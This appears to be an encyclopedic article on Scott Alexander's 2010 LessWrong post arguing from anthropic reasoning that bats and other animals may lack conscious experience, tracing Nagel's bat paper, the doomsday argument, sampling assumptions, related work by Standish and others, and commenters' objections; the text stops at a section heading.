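# "It's Not Like Anything to Be a Bat": Scott Alexander's 2010 argument that animals may lack experience

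## Nagel's question and reasoning from one's own existence

"It's not like anything to be a bat" is a short essay that the American writer Scott Alexander published on the website LessWrong in March 2010, under the pen name Yvain. In it he argued that animals other than humans may have no conscious experience. His evidence was that he had turned out to be a person in a world where animals vastly outnumber people, rather than anything about animals' anatomy or behaviour. The argument combines two bodies of ideas that had mostly developed separately. The first is the philosophy of mind, especially a 1974 paper by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose title Alexander reversed. The second is anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as a particular observer in a particular place.

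### Nagel's bat

Many philosophers in the early 1970s hoped to reduce the mind to the brain, much as chemists had identified water with H2O. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, objected that these reductions ignored consciousness, which is what makes the relation of mind to body so hard to understand. By his definition, which has since become standard, an organism is conscious if and only if "there is something that it is like to be that organism", meaning something it is like for the organism itself, not for an observer. A stone is not conscious, because there is nothing it is like to be a stone. Philosophers use the words experience, subjective experience and consciousness more or less interchangeably for this property.

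A creature could meet this definition simply by being in pain, even if it had no intelligence, language or ability to reflect on itself.

Nagel chose bats as his example because his readers would accept that bats have experience but could not easily imagine it. Bats are mammals, and few people doubt that mammals feel things. He thought readers would be less confident about wasps or flounders. Most bats find their way by echolocation. A bat makes high-pitched cries, and its brain compares them with the returning echoes to work out the distance, size, shape and movement of nearby objects. Humans use vision for much the same purpose, but no human sense works like sonar, so there is no reason to suppose that echolocating feels like seeing, hearing or anything else a person can imagine.

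Nagel wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, and he argued that imagination does not show this. A person can picture having webbed arms, flying about at dusk with a mouthful of insects, and spending the day upside down in an attic, but at best this shows what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does.

Nagel thought that more zoology would not help either. Suppose a physiologist had traced every signal from a bat's ears to its wings and could predict which moth it would chase next. Her knowledge would be objective, in the sense that a creature with quite different senses could acquire all of it, just as a Martian without eyes could learn the physics of lightning. Physicists make progress on lightning by setting aside how it looks to us and studying what it is. But understanding an experience means understanding how it seems to the creature that has it, so an account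 that sets aside the bat's point of view leaves out what it was meant to explain. The physiologist would have a complete account of echolocation and still not know how it feels. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical, could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false.

Later writers often describe this in terms of qualia. A quale is the felt quality of one experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. In his post, Alexander writes of the echolocation quale, while Nagel used the phrase "the subjective character of experience". In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers named the general difficulty the hard problem of consciousness. Even a full account of how a brain discriminates, remembers and controls behaviour seems not to explain why any experience accompanies that processing.

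Nagel assumes in the paper that bats have experience and does not try to prove it. He expects his readers to agree, and asks only what the experience is like. He also warns against concluding that an experience does not exist because we cannot conceive of it. Martians might be unable to conceive of human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that we have none. Alexander's title denies Nagel's assumption that bats have experience, not his argument about the limits of physical explanation. One can accept that whole argument and still wonder whether bats feel anything. Nagel's reasoning makes this question harder, because if complete knowledge of a bat's brain would not reveal how echolocation feels, it may not settle whether echolocation feels like anything. That leaves room for a different kind of evidence.

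### The doomsday argument

Anthropic reasoning is meant to supply such evidence. Its best-known result is the doomsday argument, according to which being born this early in human history is evidence that there will not be very many more humans. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published a clear statement of it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at his own version in 1993.

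An example with two urns illustrates the logic. One urn holds ten balls and the other holds a million, each set numbered from 1 up. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random, and gets number 7. The chance of that draw is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the probability that the ball came from the small urn is 99.999%. The argument replaces the balls with human beings and the numbers with their order of birth.

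Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, compares two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever live and that 200 trillion will. Someone who has considered only ordinary risks, such as war and asteroids, might optimistically give the smaller total a probability of 5%. This is her prior, her degree of belief before she considers the evidence of her birth rank. About 60 billion people had been born by the start of this century, so she is roughly the 60 billionth human. If she treats herself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, her chance of holding any one rank under each hypothesis, called the likelihood, is 1 divided by the total. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so the results add up to 100%, gives the posterior, her degree of belief afterwards.

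| | 200 billion humans ever | 200 trillion humans ever |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| Likelihood of her birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Prior × likelihood, in relative terms | 50 | 0.95 |
| Posterior | about 98% | about 2% |

The evidence is 1,000 times more probable under the hypothesis of an early end than under the alternative. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, turns odds of 19 to 1 against an early end into odds of more than 50 to 1 in favour. The exact birth rank hardly matters. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) estimates on LessWrong that there have been 108 billion births rather than 60 billion, but the table would be the same because both figures are below 200 billion and the likelihood depends only on the total number of births under each hypothesis.

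The result depends on the prior probability of an early end. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses the same numbers and observes that an early end becomes nearly certain unless its prior probability was around one in a thousand or less. A prior of one in a thousand gives about even odds. Leslie accordingly presented the argument as a shift in probability rather than a prophecy, and a person with strong enough reasons for optimism can stay fairly optimistic.

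Gott's version leaves out priors. He supposed that we are at a random point in the sequence of human births. Given 60 billion births so far, this implies with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion are still to come. Bostrom objects that we usually know more about a thing than its age. For example, a man with a truckload of explosives who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from how long it has stood.

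### Sampling assumptions and the reference class

The contentious step in this use of Bayes's theorem is the likelihood, because the reasoner treats herself as a random draw although nobody drew her from anything. Bostrom formulated the rule that permits this step and named it the self-sampling assumption (SSA). An observer who follows it reasons as if she had been drawn at random from a set of beings called her reference class. The draw includes all actual members of the class, whether past, present or future, but not beings who merely might have existed.

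The case for SSA begins with an example that hardly anyone disputes. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, imagines a world that consists of a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner should believe with 90% probability that her own cell is blue. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win, and 90% is the only shared degree of belief at which a bookmaker could not take a sure profit from the prisoners as a group. The example assumes only that a prisoner does not know which one she is. It doesn't require a lottery or souls waiting to go into bodies, because the prisoners may have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe.

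The doomsday argument needs more than this, because its hypotheses differ in the number of observers. Philosophers test that step with another story. In Olum's version, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows this finds that her room is one of the first ten. Under SSA, she should have thought heads and tails equally likely before she saw the number. She was certain to get one of those rooms on heads but had only a 1% chance on tails, so she should now be about 99% sure of heads. Leslie and Bostrom both reasoned this way about the coin, although Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails, and in *Anthropic Bias* he treats SSA as a first formulation to improve on later.

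Olum, by contrast, thinks she should already be 99% sure of tails before she looks at her room number, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. This is the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that, given that one exists, one should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first discussed the idea, and Bostrom named it. Olum defends it on grounds of consistency. If God had created both sets of rooms, everyone would agree that she is probably in the larger set, and Olum sees no reason to count possible people differently when a coin decides which set exists.

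The choice between the rules has large consequences because the doomsday shift disappears under SIA. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, added support for SIA by constructing a doomsday argument for someone who doesn't know her place in the order of births. More recently, *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, defended SIA by arguing that anyone who rejects it must accept the doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions. Bostrom and Leslie both reject SIA. The standard objection is that a philosopher who followed it would have to favour whichever cosmology contained the most observers, even before physicists had run any experiments.

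Under SSA, the choice of reference class can greatly affect the answer, but it does not always do so. If polar bears occupy ten of the ninety blue cells, a human prisoner who knows that she is not a polar bear has an 80 in 90 chance of being in a blue cell, whether or not polar bears belong to the class. The choice matters when the hypotheses disagree about how many members the class has. Suppose that in Olum's coin toss God now creates ten humans on heads, and on tails the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in the remaining rooms. A human in one of the first ten rooms should be 99% sure of heads if chimpanzees belong to her reference class. If they do not, she learns nothing from her room number and should stay at 50%. Olum counts this against SSA, because her view of the coin toss would depend on the mental capacities of chimpanzees even though she already knows that she isn't one. Alexander's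 argument about bats also depends on SSA giving different answers for different reference classes.

Bostrom excludes rocks, plants and bacteria from the reference class. A rock cannot make a bet or hold a mistaken belief, and nobody could be unsure whether she is one. He treats a gifted chimpanzee as a borderline case, along with a Neanderthal, a superintelligent computer and a person who has never heard of the experiment. Leslie held that one may choose the class to suit the question, counting only two-armed humans if those are the ones whose future one cares about. Bostrom does not think this solves the problem. *Doomsday, Sampling Assumptions, and Bayes*, an essay written for LessWrong readers, gives the example of a person who is number 51,619,483,216 among members of *Homo sapiens* but number 75,198,987,322 in the genus *Homo*, and SSA does not determine which number to use.

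### Yvain and LessWrong

Alexander was a medical student when he wrote as Yvain. He later became a psychiatrist and found a much larger readership with his blog *Slate Star Codex*. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, was a group blog about human rationality whose regulars liked to apply probability theory to cases where it gives odd results. That autumn they argued over a puzzle about a conscious computer program that buys a lottery ticket and arranges for a trillion copies of itself to run for ten seconds if the ticket wins, after which the copies merge back into one. The odds against winning are a billion to one. But if every copy counts equally in working out what the program should expect to see next, it should expect to win. Hardly anyone wanted to accept that, but nobody could give a generally accepted account of where the reasoning went wrong. Some participants had been arguing about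 copies and probability on mailing lists since the late 1990s.

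## The argument that animals lack experience, step by step

Alexander published his post, which is about 600 words long, in late March 2010, according to LessWrong's chronological list *2010 Articles*. In the first line, he says that it is not like anything to be a bat, at least for someone who accepts a certain line of anthropic argument, and he keeps that condition throughout the post.

### The post

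Alexander begins by agreeing with Nagel that complete knowledge of a bat's nervous system would not reveal how echolocation feels. He then briefly describes the doomsday argument and turns to a Buddhist teaching about rebirth. In this teaching, insects and other animals vastly outnumber humans, so a soul reborn as a human has a rare opportunity and should use it, because the next one may be aeons away.

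Buddhist teachers do argue like this. Kretschmar's *Bodhisattvacharyavatara*, an English translation of a Sanskrit text by Shantideva with a Tibetan commentary, gives the best-known image. In this image, a blind turtle lives at the bottom of the ocean and surfaces once every hundred years. A human rebirth is about as likely as the turtle putting its neck through a single yoke drifting on the water. The book also compares the number of insects in the world with the number of people, as Alexander does.

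The Buddhist student assumes that she could have been an insect and concludes that she is lucky to be human. Alexander sets reincarnation aside and doubts that luck explains why he is human. He argues that if he could have been an animal, he almost certainly would have been one, and since he is not, he probably could not have been.

Alexander admits that talk of "being an animal" may sound like nonsense. He replies that people who accept the doomsday argument already ask a similar question: why they are alive now and not in a far future when trillions of people might live across the galaxy. They infer that something, presumably a catastrophe, prevents those trillions from ever existing. Alexander thinks it is no sillier to ask why he is not an animal, and he infers that something prevents him from being one of a trillion bats, birds or insects. Readers who also reject the doomsday argument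 have no reason to accept this reply.

Bats and insects plainly exist, so a catastrophe cannot be the explanation this time. Alexander suggests instead that they have no experience. Nobody needs to explain why they are not a toaster, because there is nothing it is like to be one, and perhaps there is nothing it is like to be an animal either. He jokes that Nagel could then stop worrying about bats and everyone else could eat veal and foie gras with a clear conscience.

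Alexander then questions his own conclusion, which he calls weird. For it to be true, human nervous systems would have to differ abruptly from animal ones, not only in what they can do but also in causing experience at all. That is awkward for materialists, who think that experience arises from physical processes, because they would expect similar brains to have similar effects. Dualists, who think that the mind is something beyond the physical, can more easily suppose that humans have experience and dogs don't. Alexander thought the argument should make dualists a little happier and materialists a little more confused, but he did not consider it close to a proof of either view.

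The objection Alexander took most seriously is that he may have chosen the wrong reference class. Perhaps the class should include only beings that know they have experience and can identify themselves as conscious. That would mean humans and perhaps a few species, such as apes and dolphins, that are too rare to change the numbers. If he is a random draw from that class, it is no surprise that he is human, and he learns nothing about bats. Alexander wasn't satisfied with this objection, and asked why he shouldn't use the class of conscious beings if he wanted to. If people can narrow the class at will, they could also narrow it to people who make anthropic arguments, and then conclude that there will be no doomsday and that such arguments will merely go out of fashion in a few decades. He ended by saying that he still did not fully accept his own argument, and would be pretty happy if someone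 found a more substantial flaw in it.

### The premises

Alexander did not set out his argument formally. It needs five premises:

1. I may reason as if I were a random draw from some set of beings.
2. That set contains every being that has experience, and nothing else.
3. Each being in the set counts equally in the draw.
4. Animals vastly outnumber humans.
5. I am human.

If animals in general have experience, then by the second and fourth premises they make up nearly the whole set, and a random draw would almost certainly produce an animal. If only humans have experience, the draw is certain to produce a human. The fifth premise is therefore far more probable if animals lack experience, so it is evidence that they lack it. This conclusion is weaker than Alexander's claim of a strong argument that it is *impossible* for him to be an animal. The premises only raise the probability that animals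 lack experience relative to the probability that they have it, and how likely a reader should then find it depends on how confident she was beforehand.

The first premise is the self-sampling assumption. The second is that the reference class consists of exactly the beings with experience. This premise distinguishes the argument from the doomsday argument, in which everyone agrees that humans belong to the class and the uncertainty is about how many there will be. Here the animals are known to exist in huge numbers, and the uncertainty is about whether they belong. The second premise also supplies a step missing from the post, from the claim that Alexander could not have been a bat to the claim that bats feel nothing, because bats can be outside this class only if they have no experience. If the class instead consisted of beings who can reflect on their own existence, bats would be outside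 it whether or not they feel anything, and the Bayes factor would be 1.

The third premise rules out the possibility that one human mind counts for as much in the draw as a great many animal minds.

### Ten million generations of bats

Alexander gave no figures, but a commenter on the post supplied some for bats. The commenter assumed that 10 billion bats are alive at any time, that their numbers have held steady for 50 million years, and that a generation lasts five years. That makes 10 million generations and 10<sup>17</sup> bats, compared with about 10<sup>11</sup> humans so far.

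Suppose there have been *H* humans and *A* animals of some kind. If the animals have experience, the chance that a random draw from the beings with experience is human is *H* / (*H* + *A*). If they don't, the chance is 1. For bats the first figure is about one in a million, so the Bayes factor against bat experience is about a million. Someone who starts out 99% sure that bats have experience, or at odds of 99 to 1, ends up at odds of 99 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 0.01%. To end up at even odds, she would have to start out 99.9999% sure. Alexander's worry about a sharp break between nervous systems is a good reason for a high prior, but to cancel the evidence it would have to justify prior odds of about a million to one.

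Almost all of the factor of a million comes from counting past creatures. In 2010 there were 10 billion living bats and about 7 billion people, which gives a Bayes factor of only 2.4 and would lower the believer's confidence from 99% to about 98%. The historical figure is the right one to use under the self-sampling assumption, which covers past members of the class. The assumption also covers future members, which the commenter left out.

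By the same formula, the argument has almost no force against rare animals. If a species has had one hundredth as many members as humanity, the Bayes factor is 1.01, and a 99% belief that its members have experience falls to 98.99%. The argument barely affects apes because they are rare, regardless of their intelligence, and it would affect an equally rare lizard just as little. But this holds only when each species is considered alone. Ten thousand species of that size would together outnumber humans a hundred to one, and a 99% belief that all of them have experience would fall to about 50%.

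The evidence therefore favours a small total population of beings with experience, but it doesn't show which beings those are. If rats and bats were equally numerous, being human would give us no reason to think that rats feel and bats don't, rather than the reverse. Only evidence about the animals themselves could decide between these views.

### Standish's ants

Two years before Alexander, Standish's *Ants are not Conscious* (2008) suggested asking whether it is like anything to be a bat. Standish, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, took the reference class to be all conscious observers. He tried to work out who is in the class from what we observe about ourselves, whereas most anthropic arguments start from a class and draw conclusions about the world. He suggested that readers who doubted that this had anything to do with consciousness could take the paper as being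 only about who is in the class.

He first considers a simple version much like Alexander's. Ants make up 15 to 20% of the mass of land animals, far more than vertebrates do, and an ordinary suburban garden holds as many ants as a city holds people. If ants were conscious, one would expect to be an ant.

Standish rejects this because the same reasoning seems to prove something absurd, which he calls the Chinese paradox. He was born in Australia, and China has about 50 times as many people. If he should expect to belong to the larger group, he should be puzzled not to be Chinese, and might even conclude that Chinese people are not conscious. He also thinks it unfair to compare ants, a family of species, with the single species *Homo sapiens*, because the result then depends on how biologists happen to classify animals.

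He answers that the paradox rests on a badly posed question. About 20% of people are Chinese, so nobody should be surprised to find that they are not. Coming from a country of Australia's size isn't surprising either, because smaller countries are much more common than giant ones. By his figures, about 2.1 billion people live in countries with populations between 10 and 100 million, and 1.5 billion in countries with between 100 million and a billion, compared with 2.4 billion in India and China together.

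Bayes factors lead to the same conclusion more directly. If Chinese people had no experience, the reference class would shrink by a fifth, and an Australian's chance of being who he is would rise by a factor of only 1.25, which is far too little to shake anyone's confidence that Chinese people are conscious. Removing the bats from the earlier calculation shrinks the class by a factor of a million. The Chinese paradox is therefore a good objection to someone who merely notes that his own position was improbable, but a much weaker one against an argument that compares two hypotheses.

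Standish's own repair is to ask what body mass a randomly chosen conscious animal should expect to have, since mass does not depend on anyone's system of classification. He needs to know how the number of individual animals, *P*, varies with body mass, *m*. He begins with Damuth's law, a regularity in ecology according to which a species' population density is proportional to *m*<sup>−3/4</sup>. A species whose members weigh 10,000 times as much as another's is therefore about a thousandth as dense on the ground. Small animals also come in more species. If *S* is the number of species at a given mass, then

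*P* ∝ *S* × *m*<sup>−3/4</sup>.

A field study of grassland insects had found that *S* is proportional to the square root of *P*. Substituting that and solving gives

*P* ∝ *m*<sup>−3/2</sup>.

It follows that the share of conscious animals heavier than some mass *M* is the square root of *m*₀/*M*, where *m*₀ is the mass of the smallest conscious animal. Standish sets *M* at 10 kilograms, well below his own weight. If every animal down to the size of the nematode *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, is conscious, then *m*₀ is about a millionth of a gram, and only one conscious animal in 100,000 weighs more than 10 kilograms. If the smallest conscious animals are ants, the figure is about one in 10,000.

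These are probabilities of being heavy if small animals are conscious, but Standish wants the probability that small animals are conscious given that he is heavy. Bayes's theorem requires the overall probability that a conscious being weighs more than 10 kilograms, which nobody can calculate without knowing which animals are conscious. He therefore borrows a step from Gott's version of the doomsday argument. A random draw has a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5% of any ranking, so he can be 95% confident that at least 5% of conscious beings weigh more than 10 kilograms. Generalised to other levels of confidence, this reasoning implies that if a share *p* of all animals is that heavy, one can reject, with confidence 1 − √*p*, the hypothesis that all animals are conscious.

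| Hypothesis | Confidence that it is false |
|---|---|
| All animals down to nematodes are conscious | 99.7% |
| All animals down to ants are conscious | 99% |
| All mammals are conscious | about 90% |

The mammal figure uses the pygmy shrew, which weighs about 2 grams. Standish considers 90% too low to be statistically significant and does not rule out that all mammals are conscious. This version of the argument therefore leaves open whether bats, Nagel's example, are conscious. The calculation from the history of bats, which counts individual bats regardless of size, makes it seem much less likely that they are.

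Standish also considered the size of the human population. Most species are rare, and if all of them were conscious he would expect to belong to a rare one, yet there were about 6 billion humans when he wrote. He drew no conclusion from this, because humans were scarce for most of their history and anyone born human is likely to be born when there are many of them.

The figures in the table are less reliable than they look. Standish admits that biologists still dispute how the number of species varies with body size, and that the insect study left out the hugely diverse nematodes. He then applies the study's result to everything from worms to people, whose masses differ by a factor of about ten billion. He also uses his own weight both as the evidence and to estimate how common such evidence is. Finally, rejecting the hypothesis that *all* animals the size of an ant or larger are conscious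 would not establish his title's claim that ants are not.

### A die with ten billion sides

The argument appeared again on 22 May 2026, when Cucu (2026) posted *Did I Roll a One in a Billion to Be Human?* on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good. Many of them give to animal charities, so it matters to them which animals can suffer. Cucu came to the idea on his own and put off reading earlier versions closely until he had written it down.

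Cucu estimates that for every human born today, there are 20 farmed mammals, 600 farmed birds, 10,000 wild fish, 180,000 wild shrimp and 10 billion insects born. The estimates are rough because for most of the animals he uses the number that people kill each year instead of the number born, and for insects he takes the number alive and assumes that each lives for a year. He also leaves out wild mammals and birds. If one were equally likely to be born as any of these creatures, the chance of being human would be about one in ten billion. Cucu finds it easier to believe that the chances were not equal.

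His ratios show how the argument gets stronger as the group grows. The last column of this table applies the formula from the bat example to someone who starts out 99% sure that every animal in the group has experience and thinks there is a 1% chance that only humans do.

| Animals in the group | Births per human birth | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed mammals | 20 | 82.5% |
| Farmed mammals and birds | 620 | 14% |
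| The same, with wild fish | 10,620 | 0.9% |
| The same, with wild shrimp | 190,620 | 0.05% |
| The same, with insects | about 10 billion | 0.000001% |

Few people would start out 99% sure that insects are sentient. Cucu suggests ranking animals by how likely current research makes it that they are sentient, with apes near the top and insects near the bottom, and using that ranking as the prior. For farmed mammals, the case for experience is fairly strong and the birth ratio against them is fairly small.

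He lists several ways the die might be rigged. Perhaps only a few kinds of animal are sentient, or only some individuals within each species, such as one chicken in a hundred. Perhaps he could not have been anything but a human. He thinks the most likely explanation is that birth does not work like a die at all, so a species having more births did not make him more likely to be born into it. He has very low confidence in the whole argument, and most of his donations go to animal welfare charities.

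## Objections to each premise

Alexander asked for a more substantial flaw, and his readers offered dozens. Most objections concern the random draw, the set of beings drawn from, or how much weight the result should carry against other evidence.

### Could anyone have been a bat?

The bluntest objection was that the question "why am I not a bat?" has no content. One commenter was shocked that anyone could take such questions seriously outside an April Fools' joke. The commenter argued that I am necessarily me, because "me" is my word for whoever I am, and that I necessarily live in the present, because "the present" is my word for the time I live in.

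A reply in the thread conceded the point about words and rephrased the question to ask why, given that I have special access to one being's experience, that being was born in the late 20th century and not at some other time. The reply compared this with asking why we are made of carbon and not helium. A creature made of helium could ask the equivalent question about itself, but the question still isn't silly, and the right answer involves carbon's special chemical properties. The reply suggested that the 20th century, or being human, may be special in a similar way.

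The rejoinder was that the carbon question still makes sense without the word "I". It becomes "why are people made of carbon?", which chemists can answer. To ask an equally good question about oneself, one has to pick a feature and ask why beings with that feature turn up here and not elsewhere. In the bat case, the question might be "why are the creatures who write blog posts human?", and the answer has nothing to do with whether bats feel anything.

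Another LessWrong contributor of the same period argued that once the location of every atom is fixed, there is no further fact about which being one is. A man who worries that he will wake up tomorrow as Britney Spears might mean that the atoms in her brain could rearrange themselves to hold his memories and personality, but the chance of that is negligible. If he means that he could be her while every atom stays where it is, he is only describing the actual world. The same reasoning applies to the idea that one could have been a bat.

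The contributor supported this with a story about a man who has 99 copies made of himself, knowing that only the original will keep his property. If a machine makes all the copies at once, he seems to have a 1% chance of finding that he is the original. If it makes them one by one, he may reason that his chance is 50% after the first copy, 25% after the second, and effectively zero by the end, although the outcome is still one original and 99 copies. Commenters pointed out that the chance halves every time only if each copy is also copied in turn, which would produce 2<sup>99</sup> people. But their correction supports the contributor's case, because they reached a sensible answer by counting who exists at the end rather than tracking a self from body to body.

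Defenders of anthropic reasoning can accept all of this. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies that SSA does not imply he could have been a 16th-century human. SSA commits its user only to conditional degrees of belief, meaning how strongly she should expect to have some property if the world is a certain way. It requires neither a "time-travelling stochastic stork" nor a theory of personal identity.

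It is also not enough to object that a human being had to be human. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* describes a case of Leslie's in which experimenters rear three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another. A woman learns that she is one of them. Her genes guaranteed that she would be female, but she should still bet that the larger group was female, because if everyone bets that the larger group shares their sex, five thousand people win and three lose.

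Leslie's experiment, however, contains 5,003 people whichever sex is in the majority, whereas Alexander's hypotheses differ in how many beings have experience. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) illustrates the difference by supposing that fish outnumber humans a hundred to one. Either only the 8 billion humans are conscious, or 800 billion fish are conscious too. For this to resemble an ordinary draw, with a fixed number of places, the hypothesis of fish consciousness would have to be that only 80 million humans and 7.92 billion fish are conscious. That is absurd, because conscious fish would not prevent any human from being conscious.

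Bostrom does have an argument for using SSA when the number of observers varies. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates a man with a black beard in a dark room, and on heads it also creates a man with a white beard in a second dark room. When the lights come on, a man who sees a white beard in the mirror can be certain of heads. Seeing a black beard must therefore be evidence for tails, because if one colour would raise his confidence in heads, the other has to lower it. The argument works in this case, but it relies on the man not knowing at first which beard he has. Nobody has ever been unsure in this way whether she was a woman or a bat. Bostrom holds that SSA applies even to people who were never ignorant of who they were, but this thought experiment does not show that.

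### Who belongs in the reference class

Many commenters raised a version of the objection Alexander took most seriously, that only a being capable of considerable introspection could make his argument, so bats are outside the relevant class whether or not they feel anything. A reader of the argument's 2026 version compared this to a lottery that sends letters only to winners. A woman who gets a letter may think that someone rigged the lottery in her favour, but anyone who opened a letter would have won. The 2026 version had tried to avoid this problem by discussing only its author's own birth, but the reader replied that any lottery winner could say the same about her own win.

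Alexander responded that one might as well narrow the reference class to people who make anthropic arguments, and expect those arguments to go out of fashion instead of expecting doom. This is not clearly absurd, because SSA yields conclusions about the number of beings in whatever class one chooses. If the class is anthropic reasoners, the conclusion is that there will not be very many more of them, which could happen through loss of interest as well as through catastrophe. The response is awkward for someone who wants to keep the doomsday argument as a warning of catastrophe, but it gives no reason to put bats back into the class.

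One commenter suggested using a case with a known answer to test whether anthropic reasoning fails when few observers are capable of it. Someone tosses a coin and makes a thousand copies of you. On heads, one copy wakes up in a green room and 999 in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. A copy who wakes up in a green room should favour tails by 999 to 1. Now suppose that 999 of the copies, picked at random, lose the part of the brain that remembers to apply anthropic reasoning. You wake up in a green room and remember, so you are the only reasoner left. You should still favour tails by 999 to 1, because the one remaining reasoner had a 99.9% chance of being in a green room on tails and a 0.1% chance on heads. If the inference failed whenever reasoners were rare, the odds would be even.

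The inference works because the loss was random, so keeping the ability had nothing to do with the colour of the room. If the experimenters instead always spared a copy in a green room, the reasoner would wake up in a green room however the coin landed, and the colour would be no evidence of how it landed. The bat argument resembles this second case. Only humans can reason about their place in the world, so everyone who considers Alexander's argument will be human whether or not bats have experience.

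A defender of the wide class has one reply left, which is that the copying example has a thousand conscious copies whether the coin lands heads or tails, whereas there are a million times more conscious beings if bats feel than if only humans do. If bats are in the class, being a reasoner took a million times more luck, and the copying example does not show that this luck is irrelevant. But the defender still needs a reason to think it is relevant. The usual support for SSA comes from success rates, such as the 90% of prisoners who win by betting on blue. Bostrom uses the same defence when critics point out that a Cro-Magnon man could have used the doomsday argument and been wrong. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% of them are right. Alexander's argument has no such success rate. Bats don't bet, so everyone who accepts his conclusion is wrong if animals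 have experience and right if they don't.

Bostrom's own remedy, in *Observation Selection Theory*, is to let the reference class depend on what a person knows at the time. He divides observers into brief segments called observer-moments and returns to the bearded men, who now spend one hour in the dark and one in the light. If all their moments belong to one class, a man who knows his beard is black has half of the moments if the coin landed tails but only a quarter if it landed heads, so a man who sees a black beard should favour tails by 2 to 1. Bostrom thinks the man may instead put that moment in a separate class, because he now has information about the coin that the men in the dark lacked. Every moment in that class contains a black beard whichever way the coin landed, so he stays at even odds.

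By the same reasoning, a woman who knows she is human can use a reference class that contains no bats, which gives her a Bayes factor of 1, without first deciding whether bats have experience. But Bostrom allows that rational people may evaluate this kind of information differently, so Alexander may still be entitled to use his class of conscious beings, though others need not use it. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* raises a more basic doubt about whether reference classes correspond to anything physically real. It discusses a method of Radford Neal's that avoids them and works well in small finite cases but has trouble with a large enough multiverse.

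### Presidents and solipsists

Other readers thought the argument would prove far too much. One compared it to rolling a die, getting a 1 and concluding that the die has few sides. This inference would be sound with a numbered die, but humans are not "species number 1", the commenter said, and "human" is just our name for what we are. Our case is more like rolling a die marked with symbols, where the result seems to give no evidence about the number of sides.

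Whether seeing a symbol is evidence for a small die depends on how the symbol came to be on the die. If a manufacturer picks each die's symbols at random from a huge stock, a die with more sides is more likely to carry any particular symbol but, if it does, less likely to land on it. The two effects cancel, so seeing the symbol is not evidence about the die's size. If every die is certain to carry the symbol, seeing it is evidence for a small die. Humans exist and have experience in both of Alexander's hypotheses, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) his case is like the one where every die carries the symbol, and this objection fails.

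Another commenter imagined Barack Obama, then president, reasoning the same way. If he could have been anyone, it was extremely unlikely that he would be the most powerful person on Earth, so he concludes that nobody else has any experience and runs the country for his own benefit. The commenter did not want Obama to do this, and so would not use the same reasoning to justify eating veal. Bayes factors answer Standish's Chinese paradox but not this example, because removing everyone except Obama shrinks the class by a factor of about 100 billion, counting all the humans who have lived.

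One need not be president to do this. Lacki argues that SSA drives anyone who uses it without restriction towards solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being. Let ε be the prior probability that a person gives to solipsism, and *N* the number of humans born so far. If solipsism is true, she was certain to be the one observer there is. If other people are real, her chance of being herself is at most 1/*N*. Her posterior probability for solipsism is then at least

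ε / [1/*N* + ε(1 − 1/*N*)].

With *N* at about 100 billion, a prior of one in a billion becomes about 99%. She stays below even odds only if her prior is less than about one in 100 billion. Lacki also considers moments of experience instead of people. If it takes 100 seconds to notice that one exists, and the average life through history lasted ten years, the evidence for being the only moment of consciousness ever is about 3 million times stronger. A solipsist can also suppose that other people exist and behave normally but have no qualia, which is what Alexander proposed about bats.

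Narrowing the class from animals to humans does not help, because the calculation already uses only humans. Another objection is that everybody is equally unique, so no one should be surprised to be herself. Lacki replies with the example of a card player who draws a royal flush on the first try. Every hand is equally improbable from a shuffled deck, but a royal flush is still strong evidence that the deck is rigged.

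He responds by dividing solipsism into more specific hypotheses, one for each person who might be the only real one. There are about 100 billion candidates, and nothing singles out the reader in advance, so the hypothesis that only she is real starts with a hundred-billionth of ε, the prior probability of solipsism. The evidence that she is herself then favours that hypothesis by a factor of 100 billion, which brings its probability up to ε.

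A commenter on Alexander's post had applied much the same idea to animals. Suppose there are a thousand equally numerous species, with a 50% prior that all of them are conscious and the other 50% divided equally among the hypotheses that only one is. The hypothesis that only humans are conscious then gets 0.05%. If all the species are conscious, the chance of finding oneself human is one in a thousand, which reduces that hypothesis from 50% to 0.05% too, so the two are equally likely. Finding oneself human therefore shows that if only one species is conscious, it is ours, but the probability that only one is conscious remains 50%.

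This escape works less well for animals than for people. Nothing marks out one person as the only conscious human, but humans differ from other animals in their capacity for reflection, and another commenter cited this difference as a reason to treat humans as special from the start. If humans get a tenth of the single-species half rather than a thousandth, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of only humans being conscious. One can therefore reject solipsism and still find Alexander's argument somewhat persuasive, but only to the extent that one already considered humans a likely place for experience to begin.

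### Cancelling the bats

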